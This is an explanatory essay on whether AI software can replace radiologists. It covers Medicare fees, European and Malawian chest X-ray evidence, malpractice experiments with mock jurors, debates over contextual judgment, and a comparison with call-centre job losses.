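Medicare's fees may discourage hospitals from replacing radiologists as much as any prohibition would. Medicare pays separately for taking an image and for interpreting it, and it pays the second fee only if a physician does the work. Suppose the fee for interpretation is $40, a radiologist's time costs $30 and the software costs $5 a scan. A hospital that uses both the radiologist and the software keeps $5. If it uses the software alone, it receives no fee and loses $5 on every scan, however accurate the software is.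 A public system that pays radiologists from a fixed budget would still save money by replacing them, which may be one reason Katz is keener than most to do so.

Medicare already pays for automated analysis of retinal photographs. It pays a physician's fee only if, among other conditions, the service ordinarily requires a physician. If software alone were reading normal chest X-rays in most hospitals, that condition would become an argument against paying radiologists to read them.

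### Chest X-rays in Denmark and Malawi

In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink has had permission since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays on its own. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that Vara's certificate for clearly normal mammograms is valid in 32 European countries.

The best-known independent test of ChestLink shows that this removes little work. For a 2023 paper in the journal Radiology, Louis Plesner and colleagues ran it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using chest radiologists' readings as the standard.

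| | X-rays | ChestLink would have cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 429 | 120 |
| Abnormal | 1,100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,529 | 130 |

ChestLink would have read 8.5 percent of the X-rays in place of a radiologist. About one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared, ten in all, had some abnormality, but only one of the ten was critical. By the same standard, the radiologists who wrote the original reports had missed something on more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, so the software was far more cautious than they were. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software's answer. A prospective study would have to follow patients whose X-rays no radiologist had read.

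The certificate allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink for this purpose, but it doesn't show how many hospitals have switched the autonomous function on. European radiation law requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each X-ray examination, including the evaluation of its result. National rules determine who may take that responsibility and what they may delegate. A hospital that lets ChestLink report on its own therefore still needs someone answerable for the reports.

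Countries with very few radiologists face a different choice, because without software their scans often go unread. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers for tuberculosis screening in people aged 15 or over. The software's result determines who needs a laboratory test, which then confirms or rules out the disease.

A randomised trial in Blantyre, Malawi, by Peter MacPherson and colleagues, tried this with adults who came to a clinic with a cough. In the group that received HIV testing and a chest X-ray read by software, 15 of 497 people started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days, compared with 5 of 473 who received ordinary care. The median wait for treatment was one day instead of 11. The numbers are small, and patients also benefited from the X-ray itself and from faster laboratory tests. But the trial shows that a laboratory test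 can serve as the check on AI instead of a second look at the image. It is a better check on false alarms than a radiologist would be, though it can't help a patient whom the software never sends for testing.

### What mock jurors made of an ignored warning

Even if every rule changed, hospitals would still have to consider who gets sued. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in the information they gave about AI.

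| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI found nothing either | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found nothing either, and is wrong in 1% of such cases | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

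Overruling a correct flag made the radiologist look considerably worse than working without AI. It wasn't clear that the AI's agreement protected the radiologist, because with only about 130 people in each group, a gap of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. Telling people how often the AI is wrong helped the radiologist a good deal in the brain-bleed case, but the effects in the lung-cancer case were too small to be sure of.

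Participants read a short summary by themselves, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. In every version, the radiologist had missed a disease, so the experiment did not test cases in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for an unnecessary scan. Such patients seem less likely to sue, however.

That difference gives radiologists a reason to defer to flags. Suppose a radiologist thinks a flagged spot is 98 percent likely to be harmless. If she dismisses it and is wrong, a lawyer can show the jury the AI's warning, but if she recommends another scan, the patient bears most of the burden. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggested this motive as one possible reason radiologists rejected fewer clot alerts over time. Fear of lawsuits would not explain why the Nottingham readers missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked, because Bernstein's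 radiologist had no clear protection when the AI flagged nothing.

Liability also gives hospitals and software companies a reason to keep a human signature on reports, even if the human review catches no errors. The signature makes a licensed and insured professional responsible for the report. According to Mousa, some malpractice policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. A hospital with such a policy that removed the radiologist would have to find another insurer or carry the risk itself. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising Mousa's article, says payment is also often limited to tools that assist a doctor.

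The hospital wants a radiologist to be responsible for overruling the AI, but her legal risk is lowest when she doesn't overrule its flags. A court would judge her more fairly if it knew the AI's error rates, and Bernstein's results suggest that jurors can take those rates into account.

### Protecting patients or protecting radiologists?

On a generous reading, the rules exist because people catch errors that software makes. The American College of Radiology argues something similar. Its members told it that a company's success with one product doesn't show that the company can build another for a different body part or type of scan. Smaller practices would have to trust the manufacturer, since they often lack the staff to test software themselves, and nobody pays them to do it. There is evidence for this view. Zech and colleagues showed that a program can lose accuracy at a new hospital,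 and radiologists at Northwell were right in most of their disagreements with the clot software.

A less generous reading is that the rules protect radiologists' income. The College represents radiologists, whose fees depend on a physician's interpretation, and in its comments it offers its own registry as a model for the monitoring it wants the FDA to require. Hospital executives have financial interests too. Katz spoke of "major savings", and Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital system with tight margins, said that replacing radiologists with AI would be "a game-changer". Mohammed Suhail replied that hospitals would gladly cut costs in ways that hurt patients if it were legal. His reply doesn't fully answer Scott, because long waits for a radiologist may also harm patients at a poor hospital.

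In the US, mammography has the most explicit requirement for a human reader, but it also has the best evidence that AI can safely clear some images alone, so the rules are not strictest where the evidence for human checking is strongest. The reasons are mostly historical. Congress passed the mammography law in 1992 to raise the quality of equipment and staff, which meant keeping out badly trained doctors, and no software could read the images then. The requirement was sensible at the time, but it isn't evidence that radiologists now catch errors that current AI makes.

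The FDA's position rests more on evidence. It reviews each product and has authorised autonomous diagnosis in another specialty. It also refused to assume that radiologists would reliably notice faulty software, even though that assumption would have reflected well on the profession.

The College's newest programme, launched on 1 December 2026, will accredit facilities that use AI, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will assess how a facility tests software locally before use, trains its staff and monitors performance afterwards, and will require each facility to keep an inventory of its AI. Local tests like these, which Paola Clauser also recommended, could weaken the case for having someone read every scan, because a hospital that knows its software's error rate can decide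 which images need a second look.

Changing the law would not immediately eliminate many radiologists' jobs. At the rate in the Danish study, ChestLink would take over about one in 12 chest X-rays, which are among the quickest images to read. American rules would matter much more if software could safely issue final reports on CT and MRI scans, which take up far more of a radiologist's day. No regulator has yet had to decide whether to allow that based on a large prospective trial.

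## Does contextual judgment make human overseers necessary?

Many radiologists believe that even if Congress dropped the rule that a physician must interpret every mammogram, patients would still need a human to check the AI, because radiologists bring contextual judgment. The neuroradiologist Rishi Seth made this case in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*, a reply to Mitchell Katz's remark that AI could already replace many radiologists. Seth writes that radiologists interpret findings "in the context of a patient’s history, symptoms, prior studies, and clinical trajectory". Seth distinguishes this judgment from detection, and thinks today's AI falls short on both. Seth is an executive at Rad AI, which sells report-writing software to radiologists and so has an interest in hospitals continuing to employ them.

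The argument has five steps:

1. A correct reading needs context from outside the image.
2. Radiologists have context that the AI lacks.
3. Radiologists can therefore tell when the AI is wrong.
4. In practice, they notice its mistakes and correct them.
5. All of this will remain true as AI improves.

Seth's article calls it "highly likely" that AI will eventually be able to interpret scans alone, provided that hospitals test it widely, regulators write clear rules and somebody answers for its errors. So Seth argues for keeping human readers now but doesn't defend the claim that they will always be needed.

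### One shadow, two patients

Context can change a diagnosis even when everyone agrees about what the image shows. Suppose 10 percent of patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A fever multiplies those odds by six, a normal temperature divides them by six, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies them by three. If two patients have the same shadow but only one has a fever, the probability of pneumonia is about 67 percent for the patient with the fever and about 5 percent for the patient with a normal temperature.

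| What the reader knows | Chance of pneumonia, patient with fever | Chance of pneumonia, patient without fever |
|---|---|---|
| The image only | 25% | 25% |
| The image and the temperature | 67% | 5% |

Software that has only the image must give both patients the same 25 percent estimate. A radiologist who knows their temperatures can correct the estimate for each. If most scans were like this, it would be hard to dispute that reading them requires context.

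But the patient's history matters less for many scans. A badly broken wrist is visible whatever the history, and women who attend breast screening have no symptoms to report. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the patient's history made radiologists only slightly more accurate, if at all.

Radiologists don't always have the context, either. A referring doctor may write three words on the request, and a radiologist working from home may know only what the request and the hospital's records contain. In that case, the hospital could give the software all the context she has.

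### Knowing the patient and catching the machine

A radiologist can know a patient's history without knowing where the software has made mistakes. Suppose an image-only AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, 10 because it lacks the history and 40 because it overlooked or misread something in the image. A radiologist who knows the history but only skims the images can catch the first 10 at best. To catch the other 40, she has to search the images properly, which takes time and visual skill that knowing the history can't replace.

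The chest X-ray experiment fits this distinction, because having the history made radiologists no better at using the AI's advice.

Doctors already override about half of the warnings that electronic records give them about dangerous drug combinations, Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine. They can do so sensibly because each warning follows a rule that they can check against their own knowledge. But a neural network usually marks a scan without an explanation. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal Radiology: Artificial Intelligence, described the radiologist's dilemma to the magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something?"

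Context can do harm if the radiologist doesn't know what information the software has already used. Suppose a newer program has the temperature of the patient with a fever and correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 67 percent, or odds of 2 to 1. A radiologist who thinks the program used only the image multiplies the odds by six again for the fever and gets 12 to 1, or 92 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists similarly double-counted evidence from the image. As software uses more of the patient's file, radiologists could count more evidence twice.

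Evidence on whether radiologists correct the AI is mixed. Readers in Nottingham missed cancers that they could have found without the AI, while radiologists at Northwell were right in most of their disagreements with the clot software. The Northwell figures support human checking, but a count of disagreements can't show whether radiologists corrected the software by using context, such as the patient's history, or simply by looking at the image again.

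Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies suggests that hospitals track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a tool is right on 95 of 100 results and a radiologist accepts 99 of them, she has accepted at least four errors, and Kottler would talk to her. This would catch extreme deference, but it would miss a radiologist who rejects five correct results and accepts all five errors, because her agreement rate would match the tool's accuracy.

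Kottler also wants radiologists to learn when each tool tends to fail. A program might be wrong on 30 percent of scans in which the patient moved, and knowing that would help someone checking the program's results more directly than the patient's history does. However, Knowable Magazine cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which more than a quarter of doctors had received no training in AI and only 11 percent had received a lot. Manufacturers could also build some of this knowledge into the software, which might detect the movement and report lower confidence.

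### Autor's case for collaboration

The economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google make a more general version of the argument in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). They write that experts bring things today's AI can't, including "situational context, tacit knowledge, ethical intuition". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't fully put into words. Autor and Manyika argue that it matters most in high-stakes decisions where there is no single right answer and following the rules is not enough, such as how to care for a particular cancer patient.

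Autor and Manyika distinguish automation tools, such as a car's automatic transmission, from collaboration tools, such as a stethoscope, which are useless without the user's expertise. They don't conclude that experts should supervise automatic systems. They consider a machine that is supposed to work alone but needs an expert as a fail-safe to be a failure as automation, and usually a poor collaboration tool too.

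Their example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who had little recent practice flying by hand put a working aircraft into a stall. They prefer the head-up display, which shows flight data on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. In a podcast summarised in MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*, Autor similarly said of pilots that "we really want them to be able to fly a plane manually".

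Autor and Manyika recommend AI that works more like a head-up display than an autopilot. Software that measures a nodule or lines up an old scan beside a new one is closer to this than the usual picture of a radiologist approving finished AI reports, which is more like the autopilot.

Autor and Manyika's use of the radiology evidence is less convincing. They call radiology a case of "automation overreach" and cite the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues as showing that radiologists became less accurate with AI, but the measured change was too small to distinguish from chance. They think the deeper problem was that the software couldn't take in histories, conversations and other test results. But in one comparison the radiologists also had only the image, and the software's predictions still didn't help them, so missing context can't be the main explanation.

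Autor and Manyika also cite a PNAS study of 2,133 written medical cases. Doctors and AI together were right on about 85 percent more cases than doctors alone, and on 15 to 20 percent more than AI alone. Those figures imply that AI alone was right on 54 to 61 percent more cases than doctors alone. Autor and Manyika describe doctors reviewing the AI's suggestions, but the researchers used a formula to combine separate diagnoses, and the doctors never saw the AI's answers. The study is good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that a doctor can find the AI's mistakes.

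Their other medical example, AMIE, has a similar problem. AMIE is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. They report that doctors who used it ranked higher than unaided doctors on 30 of 32 measures, but the Nature paper they cite tested AMIE alone against doctors. The result is therefore evidence that an AI can gather a patient's history itself, which makes it harder to argue that only humans will have the context.

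Autor and Manyika, like Seth, don't say that the human advantage will last. They think AI won't be ready to take over whole expert jobs for most of the next decade, but they expect it to handle some diagnostic tasks without humans and say it may do better working alone over time.

### Giving the AI the patient's file

The most serious objection to the claim that radiologists have context the AI lacks, and always will, is that an AI that makes mistakes because it lacks the patient's history can be given that history. Harrison.ai's drafting tool and Vara's mammography software already use parts of the patient's file, unlike the image-only software in the chest X-ray experiment. An AI assistant designed to follow chest X-rays over time wrote reports that radiologists judged free of critical errors almost as often as their own.

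Access to a patient's file doesn't guarantee better readings. In the Norwegian screening study, earlier mammograms made no significant difference to the AI's accuracy. Medical records also contain doctors' own suspicions, which software can repeat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

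A radiology program could make the same mistake. If the referring doctor writes "probable pneumonia", the program may report pneumonia more often whether or not the X-ray supports it. A radiologist who reads the note may do the same. Researchers could measure the effect by running the program on the same scans with and without the doctor's opinion.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Even an AI with access to the file depends on someone having recorded the right facts. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system that looks for the facts itself. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a program called an orchestrator directs AI models to act as a panel of doctors. They decide what to ask about the patient's history and the physical examination, choose tests, consider the results and order more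 if necessary. They revise their list of possible diagnoses as they go.

On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent, so the gap narrowed from 47 percentage points to 33.

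The comparison favoured the AI because the physicians were generalists working alone with reference materials. Specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, as Sizov (2026) points out in a Ukrainian article on the study. The patients were also simulated from facts that somebody had already written down, so the study tested whether the AI could ask for the right facts but did not test whether it could notice that a patient looked frightened or was leaving something out. It also tested diagnosis in general, not the reading of scans.

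Even so, the study weakens the idea that software needs a human to supply the context. Sizov attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, with the best results coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released newer models. If software gets better at gathering context whenever general models improve, its current limits aren't enough to show that humans will keep an advantage in context.

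### What the defenders can reply

Some context never reaches any record. A surgeon may mention in a corridor that she is unsure about operating, or a patient may tell a nurse about a symptom that nobody writes down. This limits what software can use, but it also limits radiologists, most of whom never meet the patients whose scans they read. The family doctor who examined the man with the cough knows more about him than the radiologist does, so unrecorded information is a better argument for keeping the family doctor than for keeping the radiologist.

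Some radiologists fear that hospitals will reason this way. Po-Hao Chen of the Cleveland Clinic told CNN, in *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), that advanced AI might tempt hospitals to replace specialised radiologists with primary care doctors. Chen thinks this could work in some cases but not for most of the conditions radiologists look for, such as cancer. If Chen is right, the reason must be the radiologist's skill with images, since the primary care doctor usually has more context.

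Defenders also point to unusual cases. Seth notes that software often does well in controlled tests but is then used in hospitals with different scanners, patients and imaging methods. A radiologist can work out that a bright streak comes from surgical staples even if she has never seen that pattern. But people have no general advantage with unusual cases. The generalists solved about a third of Microsoft's hardest cases, which were highly unusual. A human advantage is more plausible when something is new to the software but familiar to doctors, such as a recently introduced implant. That advantage would shrink if developers updated their software as quickly as hospitals changed their equipment.

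A third reply, from Langlotz, is that "machine intelligence and human intelligence are different kinds of intelligence", so each will catch errors the other makes. The Northwell aneurysm study supports this, because the radiologists and the software each found aneurysms the other missed. The argument will hold as AI improves only if people still catch the errors the software makes. A program trained differently might also catch some of them. The Northwell study tested only one program, so it can't show whether a second would have found the aneurysms that only the radiologists found.

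Better AI does least to weaken the reply about responsibility. Seth argues that if no radiologist reads the scan, the hospital, the treating doctor and the vendor can each blame the others, and that vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Fewer errors would not settle who is responsible for those that remain. But this reply has nothing to do with context, and it would apply even if radiologists never caught a mistake. It also doesn't require anyone to reread every scan. A hospital laboratory director is responsible for thousands of automated blood tests without repeating them, and a law could similarly make the hospital or the manufacturer responsible for scans read by AI.

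Contextual judgment is therefore a good reason to have radiologists check image-only software on scans where the patient's history matters, but a much weaker reason to have them check software that has the same records they do. To measure how much weaker, researchers would need to give a radiologist and a current AI the same full record, then count how many of the radiologist's changes to the AI's reading were right.

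### What radiology can show about other jobs

Technology executives often cite radiology as evidence that AI will help workers in general. Seth quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that "exactly the opposite" happened after the prediction that radiologists' jobs would go first. CNN reports that executives brought up radiology several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and that a White House paper on AI and the economy also mentioned it. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CNN that AI was increasing demand for radiologists and called this a "bright future" that the technology industry could point to.

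Radiology jobs have survived. *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* cites a New York Times article reporting that the Mayo Clinic has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. But Mayo is one hospital group, and national growth was much slower. CNN cites a government projection that radiology jobs will grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, or about half a percent a year, compared with 3 percent for all occupations over the same period. None of these figures shows that AI created the jobs, since demand for scans was already growing before hospitals had much AI.

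Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) also credits the growth to collaboration with AI, and compares radiology with chess, where the difficulty is finding the point at which human input helps. Chess gives little reason to expect that human input will keep helping. Strong players once improved on a computer's moves, but chess programs are now so much better than people that a human partner rarely adds anything.

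In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, West (2025) criticizes the optimistic reading, arguing that law, payment rules and malpractice insurance give radiologists protections that few other workers have. In a random sample of ten AI radiology products, West found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had its own billing code, and a hospital could bill for it only in combination with human work.

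A reader who posts as titotal replied that hospitals, rather than patients, would replace radiologists, by having other staff take the scans and send the images to an AI company. The reader added that some of the rules may exist because the software isn't good enough, in which case slow adoption would be evidence about AI's abilities. West answered that the legal barriers apply to anyone without a licence, and that a product can be restricted even when it is quite safe, as prescription glasses are in the US.

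Both have a point, because the FDA's refusal to exempt radiology software rested on evidence about AI, while the mammography law did not.

West also points out that because the number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, a fall in demand might lower their pay before it reduced their numbers. But their pay has been rising faster than other doctors', so there is no sign yet that demand is falling.

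### Why call centres went the other way

Call centres make a useful comparison because their workers also answer questions using context, such as what a customer bought and when the customer last complained. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It also found that employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009, and that the latest decline was the steepest.

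The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing. A general slump in office work would not produce that pattern.

| Feature | Radiology | Call centres |
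|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A physician must interpret most scans for a US hospital to collect the fee | Companies can generally choose who or what answers |
| Demand | Scans have grown by almost 5 percent a year at Davenport's sites | Customers call when something goes wrong, so cheaper answers may not bring many more calls |
| Cost of an error | A missed clot or cancer can kill | Usually a second call or a lost customer |
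| Other work | Procedures, teaching and advice to other doctors | Mostly the calls themselves |

The most important difference between radiology and call centers may be demand. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer", each costing $2 to $10 for a human to answer and pennies for an AI. If AI answers a fifth of the calls, the number of calls would have to rise by a quarter to keep everyone employed. The number of scans grows that much in about five years, but the number of calls may never do so.

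According to the post, automation hasn't gone further because the technology isn't good enough yet. Some companies dismissed their call centre workers and soon rehired them. So the decline of 5.3 percent in almost three years may have been small as much because earlier software was weak as because the jobs are hard to automate.

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and it added about 60,000 workers that year, or roughly 3 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making it easier to trade labour across borders by removing language barriers. Automatic translation similarly raised international exports on eBay by 17.5 percent. If Harrington is right, AI can move jobs to the Philippines while the worldwide total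 falls, so a job count from one country could overstate or understate AI's effect on total employment.

Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of call centre workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. By contrast, a radiologist who spends less time reading scans already has other duties to fill that time.

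The table leaves out contextual judgment because both radiologists and call centre workers use it, though most of the context call centre workers need is in the customer's account, where software can find it. Radiologists have kept their jobs so far mainly because of licensing, growing demand, the consequences of mistakes and their other work. Their example offers little reassurance to workers with none of these protections, however much judgment their jobs require. Airline pilots are more comparable to radiologists because they need a licence and their errors can kill.

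### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a broader account that fits much of the radiology record. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. Hinton and most other forecasters in 2016 were more accurate about what AI could do than about how soon hospitals would use it, as we would expect if this account is right.

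An organisation that takes 15 years to reorganise around AI may still need far fewer people at the end, so the account does not show that jobs are safe. Some organisations, such as call centres, also move faster than hospitals. The companies that run call centres have set public savings targets. Revelio Labs reports that TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

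Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. Their evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents, but the distinction is useful in radiology too. Software has come closest to working alone in breast screening, where a biopsy can settle whether a mammogram showed cancer. The advice a report gives a surgeon is harder to check, because no single test can show whether it was right. That may keep radiologists in the advisory part of the job for longer, but it also makes it hard to prove that their advice was better than the AI's.

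They criticise people who identify an obstacle to AI and stop there. Their example is drug development, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They say people should then ask whether researchers can speed up trials without making them less safe. The same approach would mean testing the 1992 mammography law against current evidence.
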